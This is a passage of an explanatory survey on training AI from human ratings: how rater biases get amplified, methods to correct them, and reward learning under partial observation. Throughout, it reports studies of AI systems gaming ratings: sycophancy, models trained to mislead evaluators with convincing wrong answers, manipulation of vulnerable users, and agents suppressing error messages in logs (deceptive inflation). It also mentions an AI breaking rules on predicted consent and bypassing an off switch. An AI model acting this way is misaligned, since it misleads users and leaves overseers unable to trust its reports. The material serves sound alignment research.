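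An AI could break a rule because it wrongly predicts that everyone would consent. The collaborator may have protected that file for a reason the AI doesn't know. Levine and colleagues can reply that their formula accounts for uncertainty, so it favors gathering more information, even by asking the people themselves, when the likely improvement in the result outweighs the effort. But the AI makes that estimate too, and an overconfident AI will underestimate the benefit of asking, much like the robot that is 99% sure and bypasses its off switch. Levine and colleagues leave open when an AI should check with the people concerned.

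### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, prefer to ask people about their values directly. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you value its intimacy. The procedure has three steps:

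1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what an AI should consider when it answers a particular request, such as a parent's question about disobedient children. It records the participant's answer on a "values card".
2. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation.
3. The answers form a *moral graph*, in which each link runs from one card to another that participants consider wiser in that context.

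The cards describe values more specifically than slogans do. On whether a Christian girl should have an abortion, the slogans "pro-choice" and "follow the word of the religious leader" conflict. But some participants wanted the AI to encourage her to make her own choice, while others wanted it to help her find people with more life experience, and a single reply could do both.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the procedure with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

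In training, a developer would reward replies that meet the values people consider wisest in each context, rather than replies that win comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues leave this step to future work, so they have shown that people like the process but not that it produces a better AI. They also acknowledge that the process is poorly suited to power struggles in which one side must lose.

A chatbot that helps people put their values into words may also give them values they didn't hold before. Klingefjord and colleagues' participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards describing their values and said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them. That doesn't rule out the chatbot's influence, because Wu's experiment with swapped replies showed that people also endorse well-phrased reasons for choices they never made. A better test would be to interview the same people a month later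 with a different chatbot and see whether they produce similar cards.

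## How training exploits raters' errors

A small bias in ratings can become a large bias in behaviour. Training pushes the AI towards the outputs with the highest scores, and while many of these are good, some score highly because of the bias.

### The best of sixteen answers

Suppose that an answer's rating is its true quality plus a bias, such as a bonus for sounding confident. Quality and bias are independent, and each follows a bell curve with variance 1. A developer has the AI write 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The ratings have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's rating is 2.5 points above average. Quality and bias contribute equally to the variation in ratings, so each accounts for half of this gain:

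1.77 × √2 / 2 = 1.25 points.

The chosen answers are better, but only by half as much as their ratings suggest. The typical chosen answer also sounds more confident than 89% of the AI's original answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 16 raises the gains in quality and confidence to 2.3 points each. A weaker bias accounts for a smaller share of the gain in ratings. If the bias's standard deviation is s times that of quality, its share is s²/(1 + s²), so a bias that varies half as much as quality accounts for a fifth of the gain.

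The outcome can be worse if the bias has heavier tails, with extreme values more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one answer in 100 contains an invented statistic that adds 10 points to its rating. The variance of the bias is still about 1. The best-rated of 16 answers is 1.5 points above average in quality, so a developer who stopped there would see nothing wrong. But the best-rated of 100 is only 1.1 points above average, because it usually contains an invented statistic and is otherwise ordinary. With some heavy-tailed biases, the gain in quality shrinks to nothing as the number of answers grows, while the ratings keep rising.

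Bias and quality may also be negatively correlated, for instance if accurate answers have to admit doubt and so sound less confident. A correlation of −0.5 reduces the gains in both quality and bias from 1.25 to 0.88 points. If the correlation is −0.75 and bias has twice the standard deviation of quality, the best-rated of 16 answers is 0.62 points worse than average.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Under best-of-N sampling, the average amount of any feature g changes by

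N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the AI's own answers that score no higher than the given one. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the very best-rated answers, so the change depends almost entirely on what those answers are like.

### Confidence and length

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that errors are harder for raters to notice in confident answers. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who marked errors in the answers. The researchers then checked about 60 of each kind of answer themselves.

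| Hidden instruction | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in cautious answers three times as often as in authoritative ones, even though the cautious answers contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges of their own experiment, but that could hardly explain a difference between 2.2% and 24.6%.

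A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores depended much more on whether the AI had refused to answer than on whether its facts were right. They also correlated with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68), although this may be partly because better answers sound more assertive. Raters preferred longer answers too, until the answers became repetitive. A reward model fitted to such scores would give higher scores to long, confident answers, and training would produce more of them. Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training has this effect. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score, but the models also differed in other ways.

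### Agreement

Raters also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, they found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against the reward models sometimes made answers less truthful.

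Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose an AI endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every endorsement 1 point above a correction, the gap produced when 73% of raters prefer the endorsement. Ideal training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e^k, where k is how strongly training favours high rewards. The AI then endorses the belief 40% of the time with k = 1 and 83% with k = 3. An AI that starts at 1% reaches only 3% with k = 1 and 17% with k = 3, so a model that almost never endorses false beliefs is fairly safe when k is small.

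Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing this effect. If 60% of raters prefer the endorsement in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% reject it in the tenth, endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall. The choice formula still gives corrections a slightly higher average reward, because the reward gap in the tenth pair is larger than the other nine gaps combined.

Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave endorsements the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N sampling increased endorsement on these prompts and reduced it on the others, which were the majority. But a model that went through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall afterwards than before.

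In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at every available stage of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained one. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses, so this result alone doesn't show that preference data is the cause. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model's initial confidence therefore offers little protection against such objections, even if Shapira and colleagues are right that training changes little when the starting model almost never agrees with the user.

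These studies count how often models give in, which may not match what people experience as flattery. In their literature review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy, but found that current research doesn't evaluate how people perceive it.

### Wrong answers that convince people

A reward model's bias would do less harm if people could still spot the bad outputs. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each output. In the other, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run it on tests of their own. The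 judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; a model of people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions; a model of public votes on chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
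| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the freelancers would have done better by tossing a coin.

The trained models defended wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so students relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's program was easier to read and passed 58.3%. A student could miss the leap-year error in the same way.

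The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they did worse. But the freelancers had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens, too little time to read them properly, so their results show how well people judge when hurried. The models were also small (7 billion parameters) and are now old. More capable models would get more of these tasks right, but the experiment doesn't show whether people would be better at finding their remaining errors.

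Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

### Thumbs up

Developers can also train on feedback from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Williams and Carroll (2024) did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and their models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find, since someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training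 can produce if some people reward manipulation, but not how many people do.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it too sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI's public account attributed such regressions to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals in post-training. This is the company's explanation of its own failure, not a controlled experiment, but it fits the theory. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, as always happens with thumbs-up data, because that person may share the misconception in the prompt. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing prompt writers with other raters.

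The best evidence on how real users rate harmful conversations comes from an Anthropic study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). *Who's in Charge?* used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. For example, the AI might confirm a user's belief that they are being persecuted, or write their messages to a partner word for word. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

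In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got *more* thumbs up than average. The pattern changed when the transcript contained signs of actual harm:

- Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings.
- Users who had apparently acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average, often after expressing regret.

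People who have come to believe something false don't know that anything has gone wrong, so a developer can learn from user ratings about harms that users notice, but the ratings may reward harms they miss. The evidence is observational, though. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering conversation.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies, then used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Picking replies this way barely changed the share that were disempowering, so the reward model neither favoured them, as users apparently did, nor did much to discourage them.

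### A bias that no rater shares

Training can also make a feature more common even if no rater prefers it, because the feature is correlated with quality. Suppose raters judge quality perfectly, and confidence has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Picking the best-rated of 16 answers then raises confidence by 0.88 standard deviations on average.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built an extreme case by fine-tuning a model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a harmful answer that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the model's answers and usually placed the good ones higher. A ranking doesn't record the reason for a preference, so the reward model learned to favour the word "AI" as well as quality. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the word had risen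 from 19% to 100%.

To check that people would produce similar labels, the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not. The reverse happened in 1.31%. The crowdworkers were right to prefer the good answers, which happened to mention AI, so the result doesn't mean they liked the word itself. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. The survey supports the claim that people would produce similar labels, but the researchers didn't train a model on the crowdworkers' choices.

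Four independent reward models, used in place of the original, also preferred answers without the word when the content was similar, but best-of-N sampling with them still increased its use because the better answers contained it. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model several times eventually suppressed the word, but quality improved more slowly.

The same procedure amplified brand promotion, sexist claims and expressions of self-preservation. The researchers introduced the correlation themselves, so "tampering" here doesn't mean that the model schemed to influence its training. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether anything similar arises in ordinary training. The bias didn't grow when good and bad answers mentioned AI equally often, so the effect in real models depends on how often they combine good answers with an unwanted feature. But even a weak correlation raised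 the frequency of the word "AI" from 11% to 33% when the researchers picked the best of 16 answers.

### Better raters and checkable rewards

One response to these problems is to hire better raters, or to replace them with *verifiable rewards*, which a computer calculates by checking the output. Better raters do help. In the example with 16 answers, halving the spread of the bias cuts the bias's share of the gain from a half to a fifth. Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of trained and well-motivated raters, and their own checks found ten times as many errors in authoritative answers as the crowdworkers did.

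But careful raters may not be enough. The first reward model in the experiment by Wen and colleagues learned from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training against it increased people's acceptance of wrong answers by 24 percentage points, about as much as training against a model of quick public votes. Careful raters still make some errors, and if these are rare but large, strong optimisation will exploit them. Care doesn't help where raters lack the information they need, and adjusting scores for known biases, such as length or style, leaves the unknown ones in place.

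Verifiable rewards are a stronger remedy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right and, when wrong, misled people far less. Developers can use such rewards for mathematical proofs that a program can check, questions with known answers, and code with thorough tests. They could also reduce some sycophancy by rewarding a model for keeping a correct answer when a user objects.

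However, a verifiable reward can still be wrong. The programming reward that misled the students was verifiable, since a computer checked whether each program passed two simple tests. A larger test suite would catch the leap-year error only if someone had thought to include a date such as 1 March 1900.

Many other tasks have no such check, such as judging whether advice about a parent with dementia is wise, or whether an experiment is good evidence that an AI is scheming. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential concentrated in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, where correct answers are often hard to define and the user's approval is easy to collect.

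For these tasks, a developer could keep the human ratings and subtract a penalty when the AI endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the AI more sycophantic. But the method needs a reliable detector of agreement. They point out that users often only imply their views, which makes it hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the AI to agree in ways that the detector misses.

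## Correcting reward learning for biased choices

A developer can try to keep raters' errors out of the reward model, instead of penalising an AI for exploiting them. This requires a better account of how people choose. Researchers have tried giving doubtful comparisons less weight, assuming a different utility function, and rethinking what a choice measures. Some have kept the formula that is assumed to describe raters' choices and tried to make raters fit it.

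### Giving doubtful comparisons less weight

Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β, which depends on how likely the rater's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias. One of their examples is the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

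The method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias.
2. A formula turns D into a weight: β = logistic(k(θ − D)).
3. The reward model trains on the usual loss, with this β for this comparison.

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. Horter and colleagues chose the values that best separated sound choices from biased ones in a validation set. For their larger dataset these were k = 30 and θ = 0.40. Suppose a rater picks the feminist bank teller and the detector puts D at 0.5. Then

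β = logistic(30 × (0.40 − 0.50)) = logistic(−3) = 0.05.

A rater who picks the plain bank teller, with D at 0.3, gets a β of logistic(3) = 0.95.

If three raters make the first choice and one makes the second, a reward model with β = 1 throughout scores the wrong answer 1.1 points higher. With the new weights, the one sound label outweighs the three biased ones, and the best fit scores the right answer 2.6 points higher.

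This works only because D describes the answer that the rater chose. If β fell equally for everyone who faced the Linda problem, the majority would still decide which answer scored higher. Horter and colleagues tested this on a small dataset of 205 questions. After training, 54.6% of answers were sound when the weights depended on the chosen answer, compared with 9.4% when they depended on the question alone, which was about the same as with a fixed β.

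In the main experiment, they took nearly 30,000 test cases covering 29 biases and reduced each to a sound answer and a biased one. They simulated the raters, giving every question three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the sound answer. Then they fitted a reward model and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Biased labels per sound label | Sound answers, fixed β | Sound answers, β adjusted for bias |
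|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. When 75% of the labels were biased, training with a fixed β made the model's behaviour almost uniformly biased. The adjusted weights prevented this.

The gains depended on how accurately the detector recognised each bias. The share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases that the detector recognised with over 85% accuracy, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The detector also needed 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct its systematic errors.

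After that correction, the detector identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. A developer could therefore have ignored the simulated raters, trained on the detector's outputs, and probably done at least as well. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with this simpler alternative. Every question also had the same mix of labels, so only the detector could distinguish a sound label from a biased one. The experiment shows that a good detector can compensate for bad labels when the questions have known answers. Real raters would also express their own tastes, which the detector lacks, but this experiment used only simulated raters.

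### Expertise, confidence and speed

Horter and colleagues review earlier methods that vary β with the rater's expertise or the difficulty of the comparison. Weighting by difficulty can correct the balance between pairs, though it can't overturn a wrong majority on a given pair. In the date program example, a single β made layout five times as important as correct dates. If the developer knows that raters can barely see the century rule and sets β to 0.1 for those comparisons, the gap for correct dates rises from 0.2 to 2, twice the gap for layout. With β at 0.2 the two gaps would be equal, so the developer needs a good independent estimate of how hard the error is to see.

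Weighting by expertise can overturn a wrong majority if the experts disagree with it, but experts have biases too. Horter and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees asthma in a patient's notes and then discounts signs of heart failure. A single β for each doctor would give this judgement as much weight as the same doctor's best ones.

Developers could also ask raters how confident they are, but *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that this costs effort and complicates the interface. It proposes using the time that a rater takes to choose, which is free to record. People usually choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches a boundary on the side of A or of B. With the noise and the distance to each boundary both set to 1, a person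 whose evidence drifts towards A at rate v behaves as follows:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v)), and average time = tanh(v) / v.

At v = 3, the person chooses A 99.8% of the time, and at v = 6 they practically always do. A hundred choices would hardly distinguish the two cases, but decisions at v = 6 are twice as fast. Response times can therefore show how strong a preference is even where raters are nearly unanimous.

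*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this model to recover the average preference of anonymous raters who want different things. Comparisons alone can't always do that, as the Pell Grant example showed. The paper notes that standard datasets for language models don't yet record response times, and strongly recommends that developers start recording them.

*ResponseRank* uses response times more cautiously, because some raters are slower and some tasks take longer. It compares times only within a group, such as one rater's choices, and uses only their order. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data. However, the response times in those simulations were also simulated, and the language experiment used agreement between annotators instead of response times. For long replies, response time may mostly reflect reading time.

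Speed also indicates how strong a preference is, not whether it is sound. The wrong answer to the Linda problem probably comes to most people quickly, so a method that treats quick choices as strong preferences could amplify the bias that Horter and colleagues try to remove.

### Prospect theory in the loss function

The standard formula assumes that people respond to the difference between two rewards. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain choices between gambles, says that people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀. In the 1992 version, the value of an outcome z is

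- (z − z₀)^α for a gain
- −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

The median values in their experiments were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. Gaining $100 then has a subjective value of 58, and losing $100 has a subjective value of −129. Someone with these parameters would refuse to bet $100 on a fair coin (leaving aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities).

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapted this function to train language models. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs no comparisons, only replies that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. For each reply, let

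r = log(probability of the reply under the model in training / its probability under the starting model).

In the compact form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss is

- λ_D × (1 − logistic(b(r − z₀))) for a desirable reply
- λ_U × logistic(b(r − z₀)) for an undesirable one

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the average r across the model's own replies, so a desirable reply counts as a gain only if training has increased its likelihood by more than that average. The constant b, which papers also call β, sets how quickly the value levels off. The logistic curve replaces the powers in the original function because they made training numerically unstable.

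KTO did well against direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one test, the model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems, and the model trained with DPO solved 40.0%. In another, human judges preferred the KTO model's replies to reference replies 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for the DPO model. On one model, KTO still did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples. Later papers have adopted KTO, including *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

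This success is only weak evidence that the psychology is right, although the shape of the value function does matter. The maths score fell to 49.5% without the reference point, to 42.5% with a curve that bends the same way for losses as for gains, and to 42.0% with a straight line. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, the straight line reduced the score from 52.6% to 6.1%.

But these results don't depend on loss aversion, perhaps the theory's best-known claim. By default, λ_D and λ_U are both 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results by giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. People in the gambling experiments, by contrast, gave losses more than twice the weight of gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones, and that giving undesirable examples more weight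 might suit a task such as preventing toxic replies.

The S-shaped curve also has an explanation that doesn't involve psychology. Each example's effect on the model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p = logistic(b(r − z₀)). This effect is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to a fifth of that at p = 0.05. The standard loss gives the most weight to examples where the model confidently disagrees with the rater, but KTO almost ignores them. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this helps when the label is wrong and does harm when the label is right but hard to learn. KTO could therefore discard a careless click, or the judgement of the one rater who knows about the year 1900.

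Many of the benchmarks also have correct answers, so a high score doesn't show that the method has captured what people value. Raters don't see r, which measures how much more likely training has made a reply. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that a value function for money gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people perceive text. A direct test would measure how raters respond to replies that are better or worse than they expected, then check whether a loss based on those measurements trains a better model than losses based on other S-shaped curves.

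### Judging outcomes or decisions

A reward model can learn the wrong rewards from sound choices if its developers are mistaken about what raters were judging. In robotics and games, raters often compare two short clips of behaviour, and developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards, its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping such a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape is penalised and the crash has not happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

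Their alternative is *regret*, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable effects,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that position. The chance that a rater prefers clip 1 is logistic(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and every step costs 1. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of raters will prefer the first.

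When outcomes depend partly on luck, the full version of regret depends on an action's average value. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Regret also has a mathematical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that a developer with unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret can recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. This can fail when people judge by partial return. If the van earned 1 per step instead of losing 1, the total for every two-step clip would rise by the same amount, so raters would make the same choices. But a van trained on those rewards would avoid its destination to keep driving.

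Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching participants the rules and payoffs of a delivery game and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57, which means it typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%. The loss was 0.62 for partial return (54%) and 0.69 for guessing (50%). Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well. Rewards learned from small samples of these preferences led to near-optimal behaviour more often with the regret model, while large samples led to near-optimal behaviour with both.

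The regret model assumes that raters can recognise a good decision, which is doubtful when the AI knows more than they do. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what can go wrong when the developer assumes the wrong model. If raters judge the van by regret but the developer assumes they judge it by partial return, the fitted reward can be 0 for each step towards the destination and −2 for each step away. These values work on the original map. But if a road closes, the best route may start with a step that used to be a detour, and that step will still be scored −2, whereas the true reward of −1 per step would remain correct.

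The choice between the two models matters less for single replies from a language model, because the main training method can be derived from either. It matters more for agents that carry out long tasks. If a coding agent deletes a database without a backup and happens to lose nothing important, a rater who judges the outcome may approve, but one who judges the decision will not.

### Training people to fit the model

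People can judge by outcomes or by decisions, so a developer could choose a preference model and then ask raters to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested several ways of doing this in a similar delivery game.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
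| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested people in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not significant |

The first method can't work in practice, because the developer would need to know the rewards already. The others are feasible. Teaching people the regret model in the same game also improved the learned rewards, but teaching them the partial return model made the learned rewards worse. The researchers attribute the worse result to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial return, even when people follow the model. They suspect that the regret training didn't transfer to a new game because of fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate. Participants without this training were also already closer to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

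Rewording the question is the easiest method. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgements by partial return, and which reflected better decision-making to encourage judgements by regret. In another version of the game, with random tunnels, a question designed to favour a third model significantly moved people towards regret instead. A developer who rewords a question should therefore measure the effect of the new wording. The groups were small, and clips from a delivery game are much simpler than most of what raters of language models judge.

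### When a preference counts as a mistake

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational, and that an AI that inherits these biases would pass them on to users who rarely question its answers. They also cite evidence that people sometimes want a machine to follow what they meant instead of what they literally said.

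This is a good reply for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine the right answer whatever the rater values. It is weaker where a supposed bias might be a value. Their data include the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. A rater who prefers advice to finish a degree after three unhappy years may be committing this fallacy or may care about finishing what they start.

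Loss aversion, people's greater sensitivity to losses than to gains, is a harder case still. Horter and colleagues list it among the biases that can distort stated preferences, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues include a setting for it in the utility that training maximises. On the first view, refusing to bet $100 on a coin flip is a mistake, while on the second it expresses a taste. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no amount of data on people's choices can settle which view is right, so whoever writes the detector's instructions or designs the loss function has to decide.

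Training the raters doesn't avoid the problem. The training in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* is meant to leave people's underlying rewards unchanged. But the participants were applying rewards that the researchers had taught them, so the experiments couldn't have detected a change in anyone's own values. People who learn to ignore luck in a delivery game are learning a scoring rule, but raters of medical advice who learn to ignore how patients fare may come to care about different things.

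A developer could leave more of the decision to raters by returning each flagged comparison with the detector's reason, and reducing the comparison's weight only if the rater agrees. This is close to Irving and Askell's ideal of a judgement made with one's biases pointed out, and only the flagged comparisons take extra time. However, Wu's participants readily defended choices they had never made, so some raters might accept any plausible correction. The developer could estimate how common this is by returning a few sound choices with a spurious objection and counting how often raters accept it.

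## Modelling what raters see, believe and learn later

A careful rater with no biases can still mislead training if they see only part of what the AI did. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands before it writes the short report that the rater reads. Methods for correcting biased choices don't help here, because the rater's choice is sensible given what they saw.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what training does with such ratings. In their model, the agent knows the full course of events, s, and the rater sees only an observation, o, such as a log file. The rater has a belief B(s | o) about how likely each course of events is, given the log, and values the log at

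expected return = the sum of B(s | o) × G(s) over every possible s,

where the *return* G(s) is the total reward of what happened. The rater then compares two logs by the standard choice formula, with expected returns in place of rewards. But the developer fits the reward model as if the rater had seen everything. With enough data, the reward model learns how good each course of events looks to the rater, G_obs, and training optimises that.

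### The hidden error

In a simplified version of their main example, an agent tries to install some software and succeeds 60% of the time. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. A failure normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can suppress it. The rater believes that a clean log means success with probability 0.9, so a clean log earns 0.9, even if it hides a failure, and a log with an error earns 0. An agent that reports its errors earns 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average, while one that hides them earns 0.9, although its installations fail just as often. In practice its failures would be worse, because nobody would know to fix them.

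The rater's belief is slightly too cautious for the first agent, whose clean logs always mean success. The second agent's clean logs mean success only 60% of the time, so training has made a reasonable belief false. If the rater knew exactly how each agent behaved, they would value the first agent's clean logs at 1 and the second's at 0.6. Both agents would then earn 0.6 on average, and the second would gain nothing by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues consider this case but call it unrealistic.

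In their original version, hiding a failed installation can improve the agent's rating even if the rater doesn't believe that the installation worked. A successful installation leaves a message, so an empty log means that the agent either hid a failure or never tried. Hiding the error helps if the rater mostly assumes that the agent never tried and minds that less than a failed attempt. In simulations, agents stopped hiding errors once the rater was suspicious enough or disliked hidden errors enough, at exactly the levels the theory predicted.

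### Two ways of looking good

Lang and colleagues define two failures by how far the rater's estimate is from the truth. The overestimate for a course of events is G_obs − G if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The underestimate is G − G_obs if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. They then compare the agent's policy, meaning its way of acting, with a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the average overestimate is higher than under the reference policy, and so is the average return as the rater sees it.
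- *Overjustification*: the average underestimate is lower than under the reference policy, but so is the average true return.

Hiding errors is deceptive inflation because, compared with reporting them, it raises the average overestimate from 0 to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the apparent return from 0.54 to 0.9. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

Overjustification is less obvious, because telling the rater more usually seems helpful. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and then discuss what to do next, but spends the whole hour explaining. The advisor is better informed, but the student gets no advice.

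Suppose our agent can also write a long log that proves the installation worked, and that reading it costs the rater 0.2. The value of each log then depends on how far the rater trusts a short, clean one:

| What happened | True value | Value to a rater who trusts clean logs at 0.9 | Value to a rater who trusts them at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It worked; short log | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It worked; long log | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
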